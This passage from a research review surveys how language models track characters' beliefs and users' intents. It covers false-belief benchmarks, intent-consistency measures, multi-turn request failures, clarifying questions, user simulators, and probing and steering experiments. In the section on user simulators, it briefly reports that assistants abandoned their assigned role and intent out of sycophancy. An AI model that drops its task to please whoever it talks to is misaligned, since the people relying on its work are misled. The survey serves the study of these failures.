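The odd wording may explain part of this, since a narrator would rarely say that Marta "thinks" the wine is where she has just put it. But it doesn't explain the confusion between David's belief and Marta's. A model that tracked each character's knowledge separately should make the same prediction about Marta whether or not David was in the room.

OLMo 2 13B most plausibly uses several overlapping cues, a possibility Rivière and colleagues also suggest. One is the association between "thinks" and being wrong. Another is whether a character is away while an object moves. The model must use something like the second cue, because "thinks" appears in both the true-belief and false-belief versions and its answers still differ between them. But detecting that a character was absent is less than tracking what each character believes. The two lead to different predictions only in unusual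 passages like Marta's, so a model could lower its loss on ordinary stories with the cues alone.

### Recent models and the step from belief to action

The strongest models in these three studies are well behind the leading closed models, which now do very well on standard false-belief tasks. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the container where a character would wrongly believe an object to be, while GPT-4o-mini assigned it only 12–35%. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all scored perfectly on two versions of the classic test. In some of their written reasoning, the models identified the story as a classic example of a false-belief test.

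De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes to false-belief tests. In one, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. On five of the seven types of change, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, and doesn't give it a new kind of social understanding.

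All the models nearly always failed the other two types. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude replied that Adu would look on the chest, and it called the story a classic false-belief task. This answer appears to be wrong because the flower is now in plain view, so Adu would see it on walking in. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failures to difficulty picturing the scene. Overuse of a familiar plot seems at least as good an explanation, and it resembles the effect of the word "thinks" on OLMo 2. However, it isn't entirely clear from the story where the flower ends up, and nobody reports how people answer it.

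A harder test is whether a model uses a belief it has correctly identified. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable. There are two possible answers to each question, so guessing scores 50%. The later results include GPT-5:

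| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model is making a consistent error, usually treating Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It made the same mistake when it reasoned step by step, because its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour couldn't see the snake. The last question is a less clear test than the other two, since a model might take "reasonable" to mean that buying mouldy chips is a good idea.

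Gu and colleagues then reminded models of their own answers about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on judging behaviour rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o gained slightly more on predicting behaviour, reaching 82.8%, but much less on judging it, reaching only 42.2%. Most of the wrong predictions about behaviour therefore came from models that could identify the belief when asked but didn't use it to answer the next question. Models can evidently fail to use a mental state they have inferred even when they don't have to act on it.

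Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same in smaller models. A reminder raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%. They also tried training the model briefly before each question. On a test of nested beliefs (what one character thinks another thinks), three training steps on the answers to related questions raised its score from 41.4% to 54.4%, while three steps of ordinary next-token training on the related stories didn't raise it. We can infer almost nothing about pretraining on trillions of tokens from so little training, but the result illustrates that a model can get better at predicting a story's words without getting better at answering questions about its characters.

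Games test prediction of another player's actions more directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's likely expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, but GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less with an ordinary prompt. When the prompt made GPT-4.1 predict the employer's choice before each move, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, close to the human level.

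Higher earnings don't always reflect better predictions, though. The same prompt raised Gemini's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though Gemini predicted the employer's choices less accurately than chance. DeepSeek's model also earned more while predicting at chance. Players who switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. In rock-paper-scissors against programs of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

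### Why a belief is not yet a goal

None of the 192 passages requires the model to infer what David wants. The wine story states that he wants to serve the wine, and the model has to infer what he believes. In most requests to a model, the model has to infer the goal. A test that supplies the goal can't show whether a model would have inferred it. MMToM-QA, one of the benchmarks that de Haan and colleagues discuss, scores questions about a character's goals separately from questions about beliefs, so it can measure how well a model infers goals.

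Beliefs and goals constrain each other. If David walks into the garage, an observer who knows he thinks the wine is there can guess that he wants the wine. An observer who assumes he knows the wine is in the fridge will look for some other reason. The tenant who asks for a translation of a letter with the wrong flat number has a false belief about what the letter says. A model that notices the error has identified that belief, but it has a reason to mention the error only if it also realizes that the tenant wants the boiler repaired.

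Jones and colleagues included one task that requires this combination. Someone says "it's cold in here" in a room with a broken heater. The remark could be a request to turn on the heater if the speaker doesn't know it is broken, but is more likely to be a complaint if the speaker does. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 called every such remark a request and so scored 50%, and its probabilities didn't depend reliably on what the speaker knew. Accuracy did not improve with size among the four base versions of GPT-3, where the smallest scored 58% and the largest 47%. The models seem to have relied on the phrase, which is a stock example of an indirect request, and ignored what the speaker knew.

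People averaged only 62% on this task, so it is a noisy measure. Jones and colleagues got a much more encouraging result on another task, in which the model explains why a character said something they didn't literally mean, such as a white lie. The base models' scores rose from under 20% for the smallest to 75% for the largest, compared with 86% for people. Larger base models were much better at explaining a speaker's purpose when the story supplied the evidence, but not at revising a familiar interpretation to account for what the speaker knew. Jones and colleagues list recognizing intentions among the abilities their six tasks don't measure.

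*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests models directly on intentions, using real conversations in which people sought counselling, emotional support or a donation. In the first task, models chose the right description of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, with a separate question for each. Most of the 14 models scored 80% or more overall. In the second task, models received those descriptions without the conversation and chose which of four continuations followed. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%. A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly.

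The second task is rather artificial because it removes the conversation, and scores rose steadily as Yadav and colleagues restored it. Gemini 3 Pro could also reason before answering, while many of the other models had to answer at once. When weaker models received Gemini's reasoning, their scores rose by up to 76 points, so they could follow the inference even though they hadn't made it themselves. These results cover GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and older models, and their late-2026 successors may well do better. The 80% score on the first task is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the model only has to pick the right intention from four written options.

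## Whether replies follow what users mean or how they word it

A model has to work out what users want from whatever words they happen to write, without a list of possible intentions to choose from. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks, "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" The same traveller could have asked about shortcuts, or how to reach the gate for a particular flight. A model that understands the traveller should offer much the same help whichever wording the traveller uses.

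### A definition based on consistency

Kunievsky and Evans define intent comprehension as giving the same distribution of answers to prompts that express the same intent, and different distributions to prompts that express different intents. The definition compares distributions because a model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it can answer one prompt in many ways. A looser version compares only a value taken from each reply, so that "three" and "3" count as the same answer.

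To measure this, they put each prompt to a model many times and split the variance of its numerical answers into three shares. For an answer $v$, an intent $I$ and a prompt $p$ that expresses it, the shares are

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I])}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}, \qquad W = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p] \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

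The intent share $S$ measures how much the average answer varies with the intent. The wording share $W$ measures how much it varies between paraphrases of the same intent. The residual share $R$ is the variation that remains when the model receives the same prompt again. The three shares add up to 1.

The intent comprehension index combines the intent share with $S/(S+W)$, which is the part of the explainable variation that comes from intent. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

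$$\text{index} = \frac{2S}{1 + S + W}$$

Suppose a model has an intent share of 0.5, a wording share of 0.2 and a residual share of 0.3. Its index is 1/1.7, or about 0.59. A second model with shares of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75 has an index of 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. Intent accounts for 80% of the second model's explainable variation, compared with 71% of the first's, but the second model scores lower because most of its total variation is residual.

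Under the simplified formula, greater sensitivity to wording lowers the index only modestly. If the intent share stays at 0.5 and the wording share rises from 0 to 0.5, the index falls from 0.67 to 0.50. A model can therefore have a respectable index and still give noticeably different answers to people who want the same thing.

### Larger models respond more to intent and to wording

Kunievsky and Evans used GPT-4.1 to write 24 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, on transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. (There were probably 24 on each subject, given the number of replies they collected.) Each question had 12 versions with different intents. For example, a question about how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour had versions for different times, such as mornings, evenings and weekends. They made ten paraphrases of each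 question by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. Two people checked a sample and judged that 95% and 91% of the paraphrases preserved the intent. The researchers then asked five instruction-tuned models for 25 replies to every prompt, about 1.8 million replies in total.

Changes of intent explained about 20% of the variation in answers from the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% for Llama 70B and Google's Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. The small models' answers varied mostly from one attempt to the next. On the bicycle question, this noise made up 93% of the 3B model's variation, and the model's guesses for different times of day were almost indistinguishable.

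The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. For example, Gemma 27B had to estimate how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Its answers clustered around 40 hours for some paraphrases, around 60 to 80 for others, and mostly above 100 for others. On that question, wording explained 69% of the variation and intent only 16%. The index was higher for the larger models but levelled off, and Llama 70B did only modestly better than Gemma 12B.

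A similar test on bank loans used categories instead of numbers. Some paraphrases of the instructions shifted Llama 70B's decisions about whether to approve a loan, even though the applicant's details stayed the same.

Sensitivity to wording may be partly a result of good prediction. Kunievsky and Evans point out that in human text, tone and word choice vary with the writer's mood, personality and habits, even when the purpose is the same. People who ask a question in careful technical English probably get different replies from people who ask it in slang. If so, a base model that predicts different replies to the two phrasings is predicting correctly. Lower loss could therefore make a model more sensitive to both intent and wording, which is the pattern in the larger models. This explanation is a guess, because all five models had been through post-training and the study doesn't measure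 their pretraining loss.

The comparison between models has other weaknesses. The Llama and Gemma families differ in training as well as size. Gemma 3 learned partly from a larger model during pretraining, which may be why the 12B version nearly matched Llama 70B. The intent share also depends on the questions. If a bridge had the same number of cyclists in the morning and evening, a well-informed model would give the same estimate for both and score lower as a result.

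A model can also be consistent without being correct. Kunievsky and Evans note that a model trained only on economic data from 2020 could give the same outdated answer to every phrasing of a question about 2023, and they would count this as understanding the question. Under their strict definition, predicting a coin toss and guessing the sign of a random number are even the same intent if both call for "1" half the time and "0" otherwise. More importantly, the intent is explicit in their prompts. A model that reads "in the morning" has to use the phrase but doesn't have to infer anything the user left out, whereas Anna has to infer what Ben means when he says he has to work.

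### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often leave out part of what they want and add it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one of their arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

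The study covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. Rewording the instruction explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their performance when all the pieces came as a list in a single message. The actual drop is also larger than 39%, because Laban and colleagues counted each model's best answer from any point in the conversation.

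The models mainly became less reliable. A model's score in its best runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to around 50 points. The models tended to answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those first answers even after the user had supplied the missing facts. When the simulated user repeated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it scored on complete instructions.

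When instructions arrived in pieces, larger models lost about the same share of their performance as smaller ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its single-message performance and Llama 3.3 70B kept 64.2%. The 70B model still scored much higher, averaging 42 points against the 8B model's 25. If the larger model has lower prediction loss, as seems very likely, that helped it do the tasks but barely helped it cope with getting the instructions in pieces. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

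In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, with the pieces in a more natural order. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 91.1% to 48.5% and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 94.7% to 60.8%. They argue that the models can do the tasks but fail to infer the user's intent. They model the probability of a reply as a sum over the user's possible intents, the same kind of mixture that describes ideal prediction. On this account, when the user leaves something out, the LLM defaults to what an average user would want. They conclude that making models larger can't help, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

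That is right about the first message, but by the last one the user has supplied every piece, and the results with the single-message list show that models can use them. As a remedy, Liu, Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered, which raised average scores by 20 to 24 points without further information from the user. One of the rules they generated for the rewriting was to take facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. So the main trouble seems to be what models do with their own earlier guesses, as Laban and colleagues also found.

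Models can also fail to carry out a user's intent when they are told what it is. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, studied conversations in which the user withdraws or replaces part of a request. Eight models completely solved fewer tasks in these conversations than when they received the same final request in one message. Telling the models exactly what the user now wanted raised their scores, but not to the single-message level.

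Not every model fails this way. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and at least one model did nearly as well when the question was split across several messages as when it came in one.

All of these experiments spread an existing task over several messages, which real users may do differently. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' follow-up questions, and GPT-5's average score also fell, from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 later in the conversation. But later questions may be harder, whereas Laban and colleagues kept the task the same.

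### Asking before answering

An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, two services built on OpenAI models. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their messages, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked follow-up questions about sixteen times as often as the models did.

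In a comparison set of conversations where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so a low rate isn't a fault in itself. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to models and only 3% of their messages to human assistants. The two sets had different tasks, which probably explains some of the gap. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, but after a message that did, the next one did too 30% of the time.

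Shaikh and colleagues built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. About a quarter, such as "convert rust String to clap::builder::Str", need no question from the assistant. The others call for a clarifying or follow-up question. For example, "I need to remove a heart" could be about surgery, a drawing or a social media post. Models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing and the roughly 25% a model would score by never asking anything. They almost always refrained from asking when no question was needed, but asked the right kind of question in only 2.2% of the cases that called for one.

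Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict from the user's first message whether the conversation would run into trouble, and used its predictions to decide when to tell the assistant to ask a question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score substantially, to 54%. The assistant could evidently ask sensible questions when told to, but had lacked either the tendency to ask or a way to tell when a question was worthwhile.

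*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) separated these two explanations by testing ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

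The gap between inferring that an intent is uncertain and acting on it is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from overusing that label. The question-answering prompt also called for an answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The models were fairly old by late 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

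Su and Cardie blame post-training for models' tendency to guess what users mean instead of asking. Post-training rewards replies that people rate as helpful, and a direct answer often seems more helpful than a question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues likewise call early guessing a rational response to such training. If they are right, lower pretraining loss would help a model recognize ambiguity but wouldn't make it ask more often. Asking more often wouldn't guarantee better answers either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems.

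### Predicting what users will type

In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained base models on about 344,000 WildChat conversations, measuring loss on their predictions of the user's next message rather than the assistant's reply. Before each conversation, the model saw a short summary of what the user wanted, which GPT-4o had written from the full exchange. The resulting models, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, can play the user in tests of assistants.

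The table gives loss on users' messages from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. Naous and colleagues report this loss as perplexity, which is converted here to bits per token.

| | Without the summary of intent | With the summary | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 6.39 | 5.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.49 | 5.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 5.13 | 4.38 | 0.75 |
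| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 5.33 | 5.18 | 0.15 |
| UserLM-1b | 4.22 | 3.37 | 0.85 |
| UserLM-8b | 3.90 | 2.89 | 1.01 |

Giving UserLM-8b a summary of the user's intent lowers its loss by about 1 bit per token. That is far more than the 0.0004 bits in the earlier example about Ben, but the two figures measure different things. The summary also reveals the topic, and so which nouns are likely to appear. Most of the reduction probably comes from the topic, and only a little from subtler facts about the user's purpose.

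The last column shows how much each model uses a stated intent. The larger base model and the larger trained user model gain more from the summary than their smaller counterparts, while the larger assistant gains much less than the smaller one. The same pattern holds on WildChat. This is some evidence, from only one pair of models of each kind, that larger pretrained models connect what people want more closely with what they write, and that assistant training can weaken the connection. Without the summary, the 8B base model predicted users slightly worse than the 1B base model, although it almost certainly has lower loss on ordinary text. Lower loss on text in general therefore doesn't guarantee lower loss on what people type to a chatbot.

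Base models were also the better starting point for training on users' messages. The assistants predicted these messages better before training, perhaps because they were familiar with the chat format, but the base models had lower loss afterward. Naous and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is closer to how users write than the polished material developers use to train assistants.

The results of Naous and colleagues support a weaker claim than their "surprising finding that better assistants yield worse simulators". The 8B assistant predicted users worse than the 1B assistant. But on six measures of how well a model plays a user, the printed scores put GPT-4o ahead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three and behind on three. (Naous and colleagues count two wins.) GPT-4o did worst at staying in the role. In one test, the model playing the user had asked a quiz question, and the other party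 said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer in 61% of cases, even though its role was to ask, against 6% for UserLM-8b. Assistants also more easily abandoned the intent they had been given when the other party suggested something else. Naous and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to please whoever the model is talking to.

Newer results don't support a general rule that better assistants are worse at simulating users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) prompted six assistants to play users and checked whether at least one of three detectors classified the messages as human. GPT-5.6-Sol passed most often, in 10.2% of conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed in 2.1% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 2.6%. UserLM-2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained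 to simulate users, passed in 71.8%. Training a model to play users evidently matters much more than how good an assistant it is. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators and also found large differences from real users, which varied with model family and size.

Assistants prompted to act as users are recognizable mostly because they are too clear. Real users revealed about 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while the prompted assistants that Gul and colleagues examined revealed 70–77%. This affects tests of how well assistants understand people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service systems succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered all the relevant information and stayed patient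 when the system made mistakes. Laban and colleagues kept their simulated user from volunteering everything at once by letting it reveal only one piece at a time. Most real users reveal information faster than that, but performance had already dropped when they split an instruction into just two pieces.

Assistants score lower when simulated users are more realistic. When UserLM-8b played the user on 65 programming and arithmetic tasks, GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Some of that drop occurred because UserLM-8b left out more of the necessary information and often added its own demands. UserLM-2.0 stays closer to its instructions, but only 46.2% of its conversations were both natural and faithful to the task, compared with 80.2% of real conversations.

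Playing a user is also a different task from understanding one. UserLM-8b receives the intent and produces the words, while an assistant receives the words and has to find the intent. The two are connected by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{intent} \mid \text{message}) \propto p(\text{intent}) \, p(\text{message} \mid \text{intent})$$

A model that predicts how people with each intent write could be used to infer the likely intents behind a message. One could test this by giving UserLM-8b a real message with several candidate summaries of the user's intent and checking whether the true summary makes the message most probable. Naous and colleagues measured only how much the true summary improves prediction, so their results don't show whether a model with lower loss on users' messages would also be better at distinguishing between intents.

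## What probes and interventions find inside models

If someone proudly describes a birdhouse they built and a model responds with a critique, behavioural tests can't easily establish whether the model missed what the person wanted or represented it without acting on it. Some researchers therefore look at the model's activations.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers need texts with known labels, such as messages from people who want praise and from people who want criticism. They run the model on each message and record its activations at one layer and one token, which gives a list of several thousand numbers, $h$. They then choose a weight for each number so that

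$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for the people who want praise and close to 0 for the others. Here $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The weights define a direction: the further the activations lie along it, the more confident the probe is that the person wants praise. The language model itself doesn't change. Finally, the researchers test the probe on messages that they kept out of its training.

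A probe with thousands of weights, trained on perhaps a hundred messages, can fit almost any labels, so researchers check how well it does on randomly shuffled labels. The probe may also be detecting particular words rather than intent. If everyone who wants criticism mentions "flaws", for example, it could score perfectly by finding that word. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the probe on new wordings or by comparing it with a classifier that uses only which words a message contains.

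Even a probe that passes these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information. The researchers chose the probe's weights, and the model's later layers may not use that combination of numbers. Some of what a probe reads is left over from the input, which is why Karvonen's chess probe beat chance even on an untrained network.

### What steering adds

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a vector along a chosen direction to its activations as it generates text. Any large enough vector disturbs a model, so they compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. A successful result shows that the direction can change the model's replies. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without steering, because the added vector may produce activations that no real message would.

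A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the direction that best detects a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose two numbers in the activations differ between true and false statements. The first differs by 2 on average but has a variance of 4 among true statements, while the second differs by only 1 but has a variance of 0.1. A good probe divides each difference by the number's variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 10, so it relies almost entirely on the second number. But going from a typical false statement to a typical true one mostly means changing the first number, which steering along the probe's direction would barely change.

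Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three post-trained models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations for the two labels, $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary among texts with the same label, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that discounts noisy numbers, like the probe in the example. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of averages. To make the comparison fair, they measured every direction's effect at a strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

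For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best probing direction was, in all three models. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21–64% of the plain difference's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. In theory, a probe in one model need not have a counterpart in another model that predicts equally well, but all three models had counterparts for these two properties. Steering directions usually transferred less well, and none of this work was about intent.

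### Wanting praise or wanting criticism

Kwon applied both methods to pairs of messages about 60 objects, like the pair about the birdhouse. The messages in a pair end identically, and only the opening shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism. One opening that asks for criticism is "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Each message's opening determines its label, so nobody has to judge what the sender meant.

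Each intent had eight phrasings. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth pair, using the model's activations just before it replied. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. A classifier given only the words scored 48%, about chance. The probe also reached 100% in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters, and 99% in a seventh with 32 billion.

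The word classifier is a fairly weak comparison because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated. A probe could beat it just by detecting that a message relates to criticism. Another of Kwon's tests partly addresses this by putting an explicit request in both versions ("please just celebrate this with me" in one, "be blunt" in the other). The probe scored 90–100% on four models, compared with 69% for the word classifier, so it was detecting more than the presence of a request.

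The probe scored 99% on the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the most relevant models for judging the effect of pretraining. The representation therefore exists before a model is trained as an assistant. But the base models were tested only on the original test, in which the sender more or less states the intent. Representing a stated intent, such as "I'd rather hear the flaws", is much easier than inferring it when the sender hasn't stated it.

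Kwon did test unstated intents on the post-trained models. A sender might mention that the birdhouse is "a birthday present for my mom", which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it is "going in my portfolio", which suggests a wish for scrutiny. The probe scored 87–95% across the six models, compared with 65% for the word classifier. A birthday present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, so the probe could have been detecting warmth. To check, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama 3.1 8B, so warmth probably explains part of the original result, at least in Llama.

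Another test contrasted people who want someone to listen to their problem with people who want help solving it, again without stating which they wanted. The probe scored 71–86%, compared with 57% for the word classifier. Models evidently represent something about unstated intents, though less clearly than the perfect scores on stated intents suggest.

### From representing the intent to acting on it

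Kwon then checked whether each model's reply suited a sender who wanted recognition. A reply failed if it offered feedback, as in "I'd love to read your short story and provide feedback". A list of phrases identified such offers, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters (one of them Kwon) on 88% of a sample. These are the percentages for the six models:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Replies without unrequested feedback | The same, with steering |
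|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 82 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 57 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100 | 93 | 96 |

The probe does equally well on all six models, but their behaviour differs a lot. Model size doesn't explain the difference in behaviour well. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen did better than the two smaller ones, but a 32-billion-parameter version scored 78%, and the small Phi model did best. With 60 messages per model, differences of less than about 15 points could be chance.

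Kwon describes the intent as "discarded" when the model replies, which is a bit too strong. Llama 3.1 8B offered feedback on 43% of the messages from people who wanted recognition and 68% of those from people who wanted criticism, so the intent did influence its replies, but not enough. Offering feedback is also not always a mistake, and Kwon accepts that a kind reader might sometimes do it.

Steering largely closed the gap in the three models that had one. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding the vector at half strength raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 82%, and full strength raised it to 98%. Higher strengths made the replies incoherent. Kwon had chosen the layer for each model by trying several on the same messages, which could exaggerate the effect. But steering still worked in both models for which Kwon chose the layer using half of the objects and tested it on the other half.

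Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B towards suitable replies using the weights of a probe at layer 30, but not using the plain difference of averages at layer 24, where the probe first scored 100%. Kwon changed the layer and the type of direction together and didn't test the other two combinations. The later layer may therefore account for the whole improvement, which would explain why the result looks like the opposite of what Sadeghi and Becker found.

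It is less certain that steering worked by changing the model's estimate of what the sender wanted. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback on 17 of 24 messages when Kwon steered it towards criticism and on 3 when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference from any of 48 random directions was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16 with Kwon's steering and at most 15 with a random direction. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote longer replies, the difference from Kwon's steering fell to 4.

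Steering towards recognition also made the models less likely to give criticism that people had asked for. The share of such requests that got feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two small Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. The vector may simply suppress feedback, or it may make the model treat every sender as wanting recognition. Kwon found that the vector is almost perpendicular to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because two nearly perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour.

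Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as steering, raising the share of suitable replies to 93%. Telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the share from 65% to 45%, apparently because this prompt pushed the model toward offering help. An instruction to pay attention to intent can therefore fail even when the model already represents that intent, because the instruction doesn't specify how to respond to it.

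Steering did not work for people who wanted someone to listen to a difficulty. The learned direction did no better than random ones, even though the probe could detect the intent. Kwon also ran a preregistered test of whether models that reply well have intent directions more closely aligned with their output, but the result was inconclusive. The six models differ in whether they act on an intent they represent, and we don't yet know why. Post-training is a likely reason, because it shapes how readily an assistant offers help.

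### What a character believes and what is true

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used similar methods in earlier work on characters' beliefs. They gave Mistral 7B stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The statement might be "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor believed it.

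Noor's belief is a good target for a probe because no single part of the text reveals it. She believes the pitcher contains almond milk if she saw the swap, and oat milk if she missed it. To determine whether she believes a given statement, the model has to combine the statement with what she saw.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Many of the probes could tell whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. The model therefore represented both what was in the pitcher and what Noor thought was in it, though many more heads represented the first.

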